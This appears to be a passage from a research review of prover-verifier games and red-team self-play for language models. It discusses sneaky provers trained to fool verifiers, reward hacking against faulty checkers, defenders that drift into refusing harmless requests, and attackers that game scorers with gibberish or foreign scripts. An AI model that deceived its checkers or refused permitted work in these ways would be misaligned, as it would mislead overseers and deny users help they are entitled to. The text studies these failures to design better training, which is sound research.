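In a separate test of soundness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to attack verifiers from each of five rounds. They used the two rewards above and a third equal to the verifier's score alone. Under the first two, an attack succeeded once 95% of its solutions were wrong and their average score matched that of the helpful prover's correct solutions.

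Attacks took longer against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the last round. A verifier that ignored the solutions would score right and wrong ones alike, so an attacker could succeed just by giving wrong answers. The results therefore rule out babbling in these runs. They don't establish soundness, which would require resistance to every prover, as the paper states.

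The size of the verifier mattered a lot. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age, which is 45. The prover began with many sentences about introducing useful concepts and notations, and ended with 385 dollars. The prover is rewarded for whatever such a weak verifier happens to score highly, so the fault probably lies in the reward rather than in the choice of equilibrium.

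Training failed differently when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover solved many problems but wrote illegible solutions, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause of either failure.

Prompting a model to deceive a verifier takes much less compute than training a prover to do it. Zhang and colleagues tested a verifier this way on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The prover knew the right answer and argued for a wrong one. It succeeded in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%), and in 18 of 198 (9.1%) when its prompt added that the verifier was a smaller model. These rates cover only two fixed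 strategies, and a prover trained against this verifier might do far better. The rates are also hard to interpret without the acceptance rate for honest arguments, because a verifier that rejected every argument would reduce the prover's success rate to 0%.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. The solutions came from the model before training, from the helpful prover after each round, and from a prover trained only to get the right answer.

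The correctness-only prover solved the most problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and less accurately. According to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's, and more of them were correct.

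The game preserved legibility while accuracy rose, but did not make solutions more legible than they were at the start. The trial also compared solutions with other solutions, not with bare answers. Some contractors could presumably solve the grade-school maths problems themselves, so the trial doesn't measure how much reading the prover's argument helped them.

The evidence that people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month. The paper warns that learning or fatigue may have affected the data, and fatigue alone could produce such a decline.

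Other evidence does suggest the errors became subtler. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds, while the worst portion's rating stayed very low. In one late example, two people need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution sets up the division correctly but gives 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it calls for four gallons instead of three. Every later step follows correctly from that mistake. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) builds this kind of attack into the game, with a generator that corrupts a correct reasoning step and a reward model that has to detect the error.

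### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee report accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and about 80% for the other, and OpenAI states that the game kept half of the improvement from correctness training.

An outcome can have lower accuracy without being degenerate. If a prover is right 60% of the time and the verifier reliably identifies the other 40% of answers as wrong, the overseer knows which answers to trust. The loss of accuracy becomes dangerous if the verifier accepts the additional wrong answers.

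Some of the OpenAI results suggest this. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because it shared weights with the sneaky one. In a variant with no roles, where the verifier's score was the prover's only reward, each round continued until accuracy dropped below 20%. The drop took longer in later rounds, and eventually, against some verifiers, accuracy did not fall that far within 8,000 steps. This variant rewards the wrong behavior, and retraining the verifier corrects the problem only afterwards.

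Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. Their model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, and a program computes exactly which features of the request the decision depended on. They trained the model against deliberately faulty checkers. One checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it could not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in one from late in training it cited eight features when the decision depended on only three. The faulty checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the true score instead raised it to 0.871 on average.

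A language-model judge, though flawed, left the model about as faithful as the exact checker did. The harmful checkers gave too much credit for something the model could easily do more of. These checkers did not change during training, whereas a prover-verifier game would retrain them on the padded explanations. Retraining helps only if the training labels mark padding as wrong. Kirchner and colleagues labelled solutions by their final answers, so a padded or badly argued solution with the right answer would count as correct.

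*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that training on human feedback made models more convincing without making them more accurate, but this well-known result now looks less secure. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examined the code and found that, in the reading task, it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The code also never gave the reward model the story.

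With full stories, a newer model and a few smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward by getting worse. When the researchers cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but the original effect did not return, so the cuts were not the whole explanation. They re-ran only one setting and no human trials. Still, the result makes sense, because a prover has the most to gain from persuasive wrong answers when it can't find the right one or when the checker can't see what makes it right.

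In models that nobody trained for checkability, higher accuracy also tends to go with somewhat lower legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave weak models the opening parts of reasoning traces from 12 open models and measured how often the weak models then reached the right answer. This measure of usefulness had a correlation of −0.39 with the accuracy of the model that wrote the trace. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but came second to last on usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, came first, so a model can be both highly accurate and legible. The test used only traces that ended in correct answers, so it shows whether a trace helps a weak model continue, but not whether the weak model would notice a mistake.

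### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the legibility tax, because their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested leaving the explanation to a separate translator, as Kim and Lee do in their decoupled game. Kim and Lee train a solver for correctness alone before the game starts. The faithful translator then works from the solver's text, and the sneaky one also sees the true answer, so that it knows which answer to avoid.

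The theorem guarantees that at equilibrium the translator is faithful, meaning that it ends in the same answer as the solver. The design is meant to exclude a prover that gives up correct answers for ones that are easier to defend. In training, an unfaithful translation receives a reward of −2 and a faithful one receives at least that much, so changing the answer never earns a higher reward than keeping it.

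The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B, both small and old models. On 1,024 test problems in grade-school maths, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from an ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. This result is less impressive because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The 22.3% figure probably overstates the tax. Kim and Lee changed the training algorithm, the verifier's loss and the models when they re-ran the OpenAI method. They also point out that their ordinary prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which may have reduced its accuracy.

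Little is known about whether the translations were easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, a sign of some robustness, but there was no human trial.

In one discouraging published example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes 42 for the first day and 126 for the second, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. The argument is now shorter, but it no longer distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one, so a verifier has to do the addition itself. Faithfulness can't prevent this because it concerns only the final answer.

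### Which protocols help the verifier most

In the OpenAI game, the prover sends a single message. Hammond and Adam-Day compared this game with debate and with two games of their own: nip, in which the verifier questions one prover over several rounds, and mnip, in which it questions two provers separately.

Hammond and Adam-Day's first task was to decide whether two small graphs are the same apart from their node labels. They limited the verifier's network so that it could not do this reliably alone, and used a prover sending random messages as the baseline, which comes close to a direct test for babbling. Only nip beat the baseline, and its verifiers learned to classify valid instances almost perfectly. A simple strategy for the verifier is to pick a random node in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other, which requires a protocol that lets the verifier send messages.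 Debate and mnip allow this, but Hammond and Adam-Day think the strategy is harder to learn with two provers. Both protocols are at least as powerful as nip in theory, so their failure looks like a training problem.

Verifiers benefited most when they could not solve the task alone but had enough capacity to learn how to use the prover. Very small verifier networks failed even with help.

The second task was closer to practical oversight. GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, and GPT-4o was the prover. Half of the programs contained an inserted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, every protocol was somewhat more accurate than a verifier trained alone, with the largest gains, around 11%, from nip and mnip.

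Because their theory requires low error on the worst input, Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test item ten times and counted the items where the verifier failed every time. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier on this measure, and mnip did best. But ten runs on a fixed test set can't rule out worse inputs outside it.

### Verifiers that reject too much

In the code experiment, the lone verifier and the debate verifier instead accepted too few correct programs. The training method, expert iteration, made this worse because it kept only the runs in which the verifier's verdict was right. Half of the programs were correct, so if a verifier accepted 30% of the correct programs and 10% of the buggy ones, its right verdicts would include 30 acceptances for every 90 rejections. Three quarters of the training examples would then end in a rejection.

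Hammond and Adam-Day reduced the problem by replacing the verifier's verdict with the true label in some of the runs. Worst-case performance improved under every protocol, especially debate. Average accuracy rose sharply for the lone verifier, but the changes for the interactive protocols were small and mixed. Part of the original 11% gain therefore probably came from a badly trained baseline. A fair comparison uses the best verifier available without a prover, which was stronger than it had first seemed.

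Rewards can also produce a checker that rejects too much. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* trains a searcher to find evidence and a generator to answer from it or abstain. The searcher earns 1 if the evidence is sufficient and the generator does not abstain. The generator earns 1 for a correct answer from sufficient evidence or for abstaining when the evidence is insufficient. Suppose the evidence is sufficient with probability $q$, and the generator then answers correctly with probability $\alpha$. Answering earns $q\alpha$ on average and abstaining earns $1-q$, so abstaining pays better whenever

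$$q < \frac{1}{1+\alpha}.$$

A generator that answers correctly half the time should abstain unless it is more than two-thirds sure that the evidence is sufficient.

These payoffs also allow another babbling equilibrium, in which the generator always abstains and the searcher supplies useless evidence. If the generator always abstains, the searcher earns nothing whatever it finds, so useless evidence is a best reply. The generator, in turn, earns the full reward by abstaining when the evidence is useless. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

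The paper's remedy is to add irrelevant documents to sufficient evidence and train the generator on the result. The generator gets no reward for abstaining on these examples. Using this remedy, the method averaged 47.2% on seven question-answering benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, compared with 45.6% for the best alternatives. The gain suggests that training avoided the breakdown, but the tests did not allow abstention, so they don't show how often the generator would have abstained wrongly. The remedy also needs some sufficient evidence to start from, so it can't help once the searcher has stopped finding any.

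Training one model as both generator and verifier creates another way to earn reward without solving the problem. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write solutions and to compare pairs of them. The researchers warn of an "empty solution loop" if the verifier also trains on pairs in which both solutions are wrong. The model can then earn verifier reward by generating empty or obviously wrong solutions, which are easy to judge. The incentive disappears if every pair includes a correct solution. In their coding experiments, joint training improved single-attempt accuracy by up to 8.7% over ordinary reinforcement learning, which would not have happened if the generator had collapsed.

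## Defenders that refuse everything

A defender that refuses every prompt in a red-team game is similar to the generator that abstains from every question. Suppose the defender earns 1 for a harmless response and −1 for a harmful one, and the attacker earns the opposite. A refusal is always harmless, so this defender earns the maximum and the attacker gets −1, whatever the prompt. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is also subgame-perfect, because refusing is a best reply to every possible prompt.

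If the defender refuses everything, the overseer learns nothing from the play, because they could have predicted that it would respond well to harmful requests and badly to harmless ones.

A perfect defender, which refuses only harmful requests, would also earn 1 every time. But real defenders misjudge some requests. If answering has a 1% chance of doing harm, it earns 0.98 on average, while refusing still earns 1. Training therefore pushes an imperfect defender to refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. The reward is at fault, because players who reached the informative outcome would not stay there.

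A KL penalty does little to stop this at the strengths researchers use. Liu and colleagues set its weight to 0.01 in their system, Self-RedTeam. At that weight, the penalty for the earlier example's shift from 10% to 90% refusal is only about 0.018.

### What the safety theorems leave open

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of their idealised game, the defender responds safely to every prompt. An unsafe response scores −1, a bare refusal scores 0, and any other safe response scores at least 0. If the defender responded unsafely to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score to −1. The defender could then switch to refusing everything and score at least 0, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

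The defender that always refuses, which the proof uses as a fallback, satisfies the theorem's conclusion and can also be part of an equilibrium. Suppose the attacker sends only requests for which no safe answer beats a refusal, such as requests for help with blackmail. The defender refuses everything and scores 0. It can't score higher on the prompts it receives, and the attacker can't lower its score by sending other prompts. The attacker never sends harmless questions, so the defender loses nothing by refusing them.

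*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), a red-team game with separate attacker and defender models, uses subgame-perfect equilibrium instead. The paper assumes that every prompt has a refusal or other safe fallback with a reward of at least 0. At equilibrium, the defender gives only responses that earn the highest reward available for the prompt, so every response earns at least 0, which the paper defines as safe. This is stronger than a guarantee about average reward, which a random mixture of good and bad responses could meet.

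The stronger condition requires a best reply to every prompt, including harmless questions that the attacker never sends. If a good answer to one of these questions has a higher payoff than a refusal, the defender in the blackmail example fails this condition. However, the theorem doesn't require good answers to have higher payoffs. If the reward covers only harmlessness, a defender that refuses everything still meets the condition.

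Liu and colleagues also suggest treating their extra training rewards as limits on which strategies the players may use, including a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They state that the theorem then applies unchanged, but its proof falls back on a defender that always refuses, which the new rule forbids. The proof can be repaired if some permitted defender is safe on every prompt. Such a defender would have to answer harmless requests and avoid harm on the rest, so the repaired proof assumes the ability that the training is supposed to produce.

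### Paying the defender to answer

The usual remedy is to include harmless requests that look dangerous in the training prompts and reward the defender for answering them. Self-RedTeam starts from 26,000 seed requests, half harmful and half harmless. One harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and a harmless counterpart asks for one that reads public government files. The attacker rewrites half of each kind to look more suspicious or more innocent, and the defender sees the other half unchanged.

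A classifier then judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The defender gains or loses $r_{\text{harm}}$ for the harmlessness of its response, and gains or loses $r_{\text{ref}}$ for refusing or not refusing correctly. Leaving out a small reward for formatting, its payoffs are:

| Defender's response | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
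|---|---|---|
| Refusal | $r_{\text{harm}}+r_{\text{ref}}$ | $r_{\text{harm}}-r_{\text{ref}}$ |
| Full answer | $-r_{\text{harm}}-r_{\text{ref}}$ | $r_{\text{harm}}+r_{\text{ref}}$ |

Liu and colleagues do not work out when this reward favors refusing, but the answer follows from the table. Suppose the defender thinks a prompt is harmful with probability $q$. Refusing earns $r_{\text{harm}}-(1-2q)\,r_{\text{ref}}$ on average, and answering earns $(1-2q)(r_{\text{harm}}+r_{\text{ref}})$. Refusing is at least as good when

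$$q \ge \frac{r_{\text{ref}}}{r_{\text{harm}}+2r_{\text{ref}}}.$$

With equal weights, the threshold is 1/3, so the defender does best to refuse a group of similar prompts even if only a third of them are harmful. Wen and colleagues use the same two terms with weights of 1 and 0.5, which lowers the threshold to 1/4. Without a refusal term, the threshold is 0, so refusing is never worse than answering.

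Making $r_{\text{ref}}$ larger raises the threshold, but never as far as ½. If half the prompts are harmful and the defender can't tell which, $q$ is ½ for all of them, and refusing everything beats answering everything at any weights. The designers could change this by using more harmless prompts or by raising the stakes on harmless prompts alone. With equal initial weights, tripling the refusal term for harmless prompts raises the threshold to 3/5. But a defender that still can't tell the prompts apart would then answer all of them, including the harmful ones. Changing the weights only determines whether such a defender does better by refusing everything or answering everything, so any real improvement requires telling the prompts apart.

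The table omits a third kind of response, the vague, cooperative-sounding reply that neither refuses nor provides anything harmful. It earns $r_{\text{harm}}-r_{\text{ref}}$ on a harmful prompt, and on a harmless one it earns as much as a full answer, because the reward doesn't measure usefulness. It therefore never does worse than a full answer. It beats refusal when $q$ is below ½ and ties with it at ½, so universal refusal is still a best reply to the evenly mixed prompts, but not the only one.

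Self-play training cut Qwen2.5-14B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, from 36.9% to 21.0%. The hidden-reasoning format is a more likely cause than evasiveness, because a version without it scored 37.7%. Liu and colleagues restored the score by also training on ordinary answers from the original model.

A judge's mistakes can make refusal the higher-reward choice even on plainly harmless requests. Wen and colleagues count "controversial" responses as harmful. With their weights, refusing a harmless request gives a reward of 0.5. Answering it gives 1.5 if the judge labels the answer safe and −0.5 if harmful, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the judge would label the answer harmful more than half the time.

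### Does the attacker have a reason to move?

Universal refusal is an equilibrium only if the attacker also cannot gain by changing its strategy. In Self-RedTeam, when the defender always refuses, the attacker gains $2r_{\text{ref}}$ by turning a harmful seed into a harmless prompt. But it also receives $r_{\text{rev}}$ for keeping the seed's original intent and loses $r_{\text{rev}}$ for changing it, so the switch lowers this part of its reward by $2r_{\text{rev}}$.

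If $r_{\text{ref}}$ is larger, the attacker switches, the rewritten prompts become harmless, and the defender does better by answering them, so refusing everything is no longer an equilibrium. If $r_{\text{rev}}$ is at least as large, the attacker doesn't switch, and a defender that can't distinguish the prompts keeps refusing them. The reward for faithful rewriting is meant to reduce over-refusal by keeping the mix of prompts balanced, but in this case it removes the attacker's means of punishing a defender that refuses everything.

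Two features of Self-RedTeam make the complete collapse unlikely. Half of the prompts reach the defender unaltered, and it can presumably recognise many of the harmless ones. A classifier labels the rewritten prompts by reading them, so a model of similar ability should be able to tell many of the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

MAGIC has less protection against universal refusal. Its attacker rewrites all the training requests, and the refusal reward depends on whether the original request was harmful. The attacker can't change that label, so against a defender that always refuses, every correctly formatted rewrite earns the attacker the same reward. If the rewrites hide which requests were harmful, universal refusal is an equilibrium whatever the weights. The defender also loses reward for answering a harmless prompt if the attacker made it from a harmful request.

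### Over-refusal in trained models

Supervised training gives the plainest example of what happens without harmless prompts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed only the harmful part from a set of harmful requests. For example, a request to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents became one about accessing the cabinet legally. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model, whose refusals had previously been removed, on the original harmful requests alone. Its refusal rate on the harmless versions rose from 3.6% to 100%. It still refused 96% of them after the researchers reworded them to remove much of the original detail.

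Adversarial training can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues compared their method with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations and trains it to behave safely anyway. They tested over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound unsafe. After latent adversarial training, the share of questions Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4% (one question), and the share Qwen2.5-7B answered fell from 94.8% to 55.2%.

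Even the Llama model answered 82% of the harmless prompts in the WildJailbreak dataset, which are written to resemble attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The large gap between the two base models suggests that the training settings suited one much worse than the other. Liu and colleagues note that the method is sensitive to details such as which layers it targets. The result shows how far over-refusal can go when training rewards robustness, but it does not directly test the equilibrium in a red-team game because the adversary did not write prompts.

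Wen and colleagues saw the reverse pattern when they removed the game and trained Qwen2.5-7B by itself on unmodified harmful requests. The model answered 99.6% of XSTest, more than before training, but its compliance on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell from 99.2% to 49.6%. A researcher who ran only XSTest would have concluded that over-refusal had disappeared. Training with the full game gave 94.5% on XSTest and 96.8% on WildJailbreak.

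In Self-RedTeam, hidden reasoning seemed to help Llama answer many more harmless prompts. When trained without hidden reasoning or extra training on ordinary answers, the model answered 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Adding reasoning raised this to 85.2%, and adding the extra training as well raised it to 93.6%.

The model also became easier to attack. Harmful prompts from the same dataset succeeded 2.4% of the time without reasoning and 14.0% with it. A rough calculation suggests that reasoning mainly changed how readily the model refused and hardly improved its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It assumes that each model refuses whenever a normally distributed suspicion score passes a cut-off. The average scores for harmful and harmless prompts are then about 2.05 standard deviations apart without reasoning, about 2.1 with it, and about 2.3 with the full method.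 These figures are approximate because the attack rate counts harmful responses, and some safe responses are not refusals.

Reasoning had the opposite effect in MAGIC. When Wen and colleagues required their Qwen defender to reason in a set format, its XSTest compliance dropped from 0.945 to 0.700, and they removed the requirement. Reasoning before answering therefore does not reliably reduce over-refusal, at least in small models that did not originally do it.

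### Which harmless prompts to include

A remedy based on harmless prompts depends heavily on the choice of prompts. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small model to write a short safety prefix for each prompt, while the main model stays frozen. They warn that training on harmful requests alone can lead the small model to write the same refusal prefix for every input, which would make the main model refuse everything.

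The researchers add arithmetic questions to the training and score the main model's answers for correctness. A correct answer scores between 0.8 and 1, with shorter answers scoring higher, and a refusal scores 0. If half the prompts are arithmetic, a fixed refusal prefix averages at most 0.5, while one that blocks only harmful requests can average at least 0.9. This removes the incentive to refuse everything. But a prefix that refuses everything except arithmetic could score just as well, because arithmetic questions look nothing like harmful requests. The researchers use arithmetic and general-knowledge tests to check for lost ability, but these would not reveal refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

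Xue and colleagues compared two sets of harmless examples. The Llama model fine-tuned with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, refused 95.75% of arithmetic questions. When they instead used 248 harmless examples built from the cleaned-up harmful requests, it refused 0.99%. The same change cut a Qwen model's refusals from 30.4% to zero.

Their explanation is that a model learns to refuse the harmless wording that surrounds a harmful request, and only harmless examples with the same wording can undo this. This fits the filing-cabinet results well but the arithmetic results less well, since arithmetic problems do not resemble the harmful requests either. With the remedy, attacks on one benchmark succeeded 8.0% of the time instead of 1.4%, and the Llama model still refused 56% of the harmless requests in another.

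*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses only harmful prompts in its reinforcement-learning stage, so $q$ is always 1 and refusal is the only good reply. The defender, Llama-3.1-8B, receives a reward of 0 for complying and at least 0.55 for refusing, with a bonus for refusals that give a reason and suggest something constructive.

They give two reasons for leaving out harmless prompts. The model already handles these prompts well, so they would provide almost no training signal. They also train only a small adapter and keep the original weights frozen, which they expect to preserve helpfulness. The second reason is weak, because the adapter can change the response to any prompt, including a harmless one. Weak training may be all that limited the damage at this stage. The algorithm learns from differences between several responses to one prompt, but the model usually refused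 every time or complied every time, so it had little to learn from. After training, the model refused 48% of the rewritten attacks that had worked on the original model.

A second stage then fine-tunes the model on its best refusals, together with ordinary Alpaca requests and helpful answers. The final defender refused none of 100 new Alpaca requests, but this is weak evidence about over-refusal because its harmless training data also came from Alpaca. Its average score for harmful compliance fell by 43.2% across five kinds of attack it had not trained on, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, also fell, from 7.42 to 5.50. It also refused more XSTest prompts, mainly questions involving fiction or role-play. The researchers expected their attacker to discover fictional framings as a disguise, and the Alpaca examples probably did little to teach the defender that such framings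 can be harmless.

### Wider attacks and competing rewards

*DACE* (Yu, Wen et al., 2026) keeps MAGIC's harm and refusal rewards but changes which attacks the defender meets. The attacker gets a bonus for covering neglected combinations of 12 risk categories and 10 attack styles. Successful attacks go into a pool, and the defender faces some of them again later. DACE keeps a running estimate of each attack's chance of success, giving old evidence less weight each round, and favors attacks that look dangerous or uncertain when sampling from the pool. An attack also counts as successful if the defender refuses a harmless request, so the defender can face harmless prompts again after wrongly refusing them.

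The refusal threshold has the same formula as before, so any improvement has to come from seeing a wider range of prompts. Yu and colleagues report these shares of harmless prompts answered:

| Model and test | Starting model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 94.0% | 90.4% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, XSTest | 93.6% | 92.4% | 88.8% | 92.0% |
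| Qwen2.5-14B, WildJailbreak | 100.0% | 99.2% | 94.4% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 90.8% | 94.9% | 93.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 93.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% |

None of these defenders comes close to universal refusal. DACE does better than MAGIC on both tests with the larger Qwen model, and it reduces successful WildJailbreak attacks on the smaller one from 19.8% to 6.8%. With Llama, it answers 1.4 percentage points less of XSTest than the starting model did. That is three or four questions, and Liu and colleagues measured the same starting model at 92.4%, so the drop may be noise. The Self-RedTeam figures for Llama are less comparable than the rest, because Wen and colleagues copied them from the original paper without re-running the model.

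Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, try to improve the defender's judgement instead. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, plays both sides of the contest within one response. On a harmful prompt, it earns reward for harmful reasoning, up to a cap, and separate reward for a safe final answer. Exploring the dangerous reading of a request is meant to help the model judge whether that reading is correct. On harmless prompts, the model earns reward for helpfulness, which Kim and Kumar include to prevent collapse into strict refusal. This also closes the loophole for vague replies, at least on those prompts.

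The way rewards were assigned made a large difference. When the sum of both rewards applied to the whole response, the answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers there less helpful. When training skipped responses whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful. Training was stable only when the reasoning and the answer each received its own reward.

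The final model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance, compared with 0.892 for a model rewarded only for its final answer. The version with summed rewards had problems in training but still scored 0.910.

The measure is poorly suited to detecting over-refusal. It is a quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the two squared scores), so it favors models with uneven scores. A model that is perfectly safe and answers 80% of harmless prompts scores 0.906, higher than one that scores 0.90 on both. A model that refuses everything would get 0.71, whereas a geometric mean would give it 0.

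The method also has a drawback that the other remedies avoid. In one published example, the model works through the steps of a blackmail scheme in its reasoning before declining to help, so a developer who shows users the reasoning would reveal part of what the model left out of its answer.

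## Attackers that stop producing useful attacks

An attacker can ruin a red-team game as thoroughly as a defender that refuses everything. It can decline to write attacks or keep sending the same kind. It can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is a failure, but rarely the kind the overseer is looking for. It can also break the rules of the scenario, for example by turning a harmless request into a harmful one and claiming a win when the defender refuses. In each case, the overseer learns little about how the defender will handle a new request.

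### Declining to attack

Most attackers start as models trained to refuse harmful requests, and an instruction to write a hostile prompt resembles that kind of request. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, report that Llama-3.1-8B refuses to write attacks, as Liu and colleagues had found. Paulus and colleagues' system, AdvGame, trains a separate attacker and defender. For the Llama runs, they started the attacker from a copy of the model with its refusals removed, but they could use Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker unmodified.

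Declining to attack is not usually an equilibrium, because if some attack would succeed, the attacker gains by sending it. But a model that never tries an attack never receives the reward for one, so training doesn't find the better strategy. Declining is an equilibrium only when no available attack can succeed, because the attacker then loses nothing by declining.

Sharing weights between the attacker and defender probably makes this worse. Self-RedTeam does this, so an update that teaches the defender to refuse dangerous-looking text may also make the attacker reluctant to write it. Paulus and colleagues also see the reverse conflict, because a model that will write harmful attacks when prompted correctly is unsafe as a defender. Separate weights avoid both problems and remove one route to collusion, but they require a second model. AdvGame's experiments don't test shared weights, so the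 size of the benefit is unknown.

Separate weights don't help if the attacker avoids producing attacks from the start. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft trained separate attackers in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) and found that safety-trained reasoning models often recognised the task as adversarial and censored themselves. They added a reward for the attacker's reasoning that falls to zero if the model does not commit to the task. Removing a model's refusals was not enough, because uncensored models were not necessarily good attackers.

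A willing attacker can also fail to improve if it is too weak. The Microsoft system uses GRPO, a method that samples several outputs for the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attack in a group scores the same, as when they all fail, none is reinforced. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore train the attacker alone before the defender starts adapting. They also score the attacker's prompts as well as the defender's responses, so that failed attacks can still differ in reward.

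### Winning with gibberish

Paulus and colleagues argue that a strictly zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. In AdvGame, the defender should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by withholding the harmful content and offering safe, related information. Gibberish does neither, so if the attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign reversed, the attacker can win with any prompt that makes the defender produce gibberish.

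AdvGame swaps the two standards instead. The attacker earns reward for compliance when the original request is harmful and for deflection when it is harmless. The table gives illustrative scores out of 10 for responses to a harmful request. The deflection scores follow AdvGame's rubric, which puts unreadable text at the bottom and a bare refusal in the middle.

| Defender's response | Deflection | Compliance | Attacker's reward, sign reversed | Attacker's reward, swapped |
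|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 9 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| Bare refusal | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

If the sign is reversed, the attacker gains as much from gibberish as from a harmful answer, but with the swap it gains no more from gibberish than from a refusal.

A perfect defender would never produce gibberish, so this outcome would not occur at the ideal equilibrium. Paulus and colleagues worry that training won't get close to that equilibrium while the attacker has such an easy way to win. But they report no run with a sign-reversed reward, so they have not shown that this happens.

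The argument also depends on how the judge scores gibberish, perhaps more than on whether the game is zero-sum. Self-RedTeam's classifiers detect harm and refusal. If they detect neither in a gibberish answer, then with equal weights the attacker earns 0 for that answer on a harmful prompt, compared with $2r_{\text{harm}}$ for a harmful answer, and its lowest possible game reward on a harmless prompt. The attacker therefore has little incentive to elicit gibberish.

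The Microsoft game is a clearer counterexample. On harmful objectives, the attacker earns a score $A$ between 0 and 1 for how far the response meets the objective, and the defender earns $1-A$. Apart from the attacker's extra rewards, the players' interests are therefore completely opposed. Gibberish earns the attacker nothing because the response has to be on topic, but it earns the defender a full point, so the risk of degenerate play shifts to the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to cancel the defender's reward when it replied to English requests largely in a non-Latin script, which could fool the scorer.

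### Repeating one kind of attack

If the defender is fixed, rewarding an attacker only for success encourages it to repeat its best tactic. Suppose one tactic works 60% of the time and another 50%. An attacker that uses both equally succeeds 55% of the time, so it earns more reward by using only the first. The reward is flawed because it counts only successes, even though the overseer would learn more from the mixture.

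A KL penalty can preserve some variety if it is strong enough. The optimal attacker then uses each tactic in proportion to

$$p_{\text{ref}} \times e^{\,r/\beta},$$

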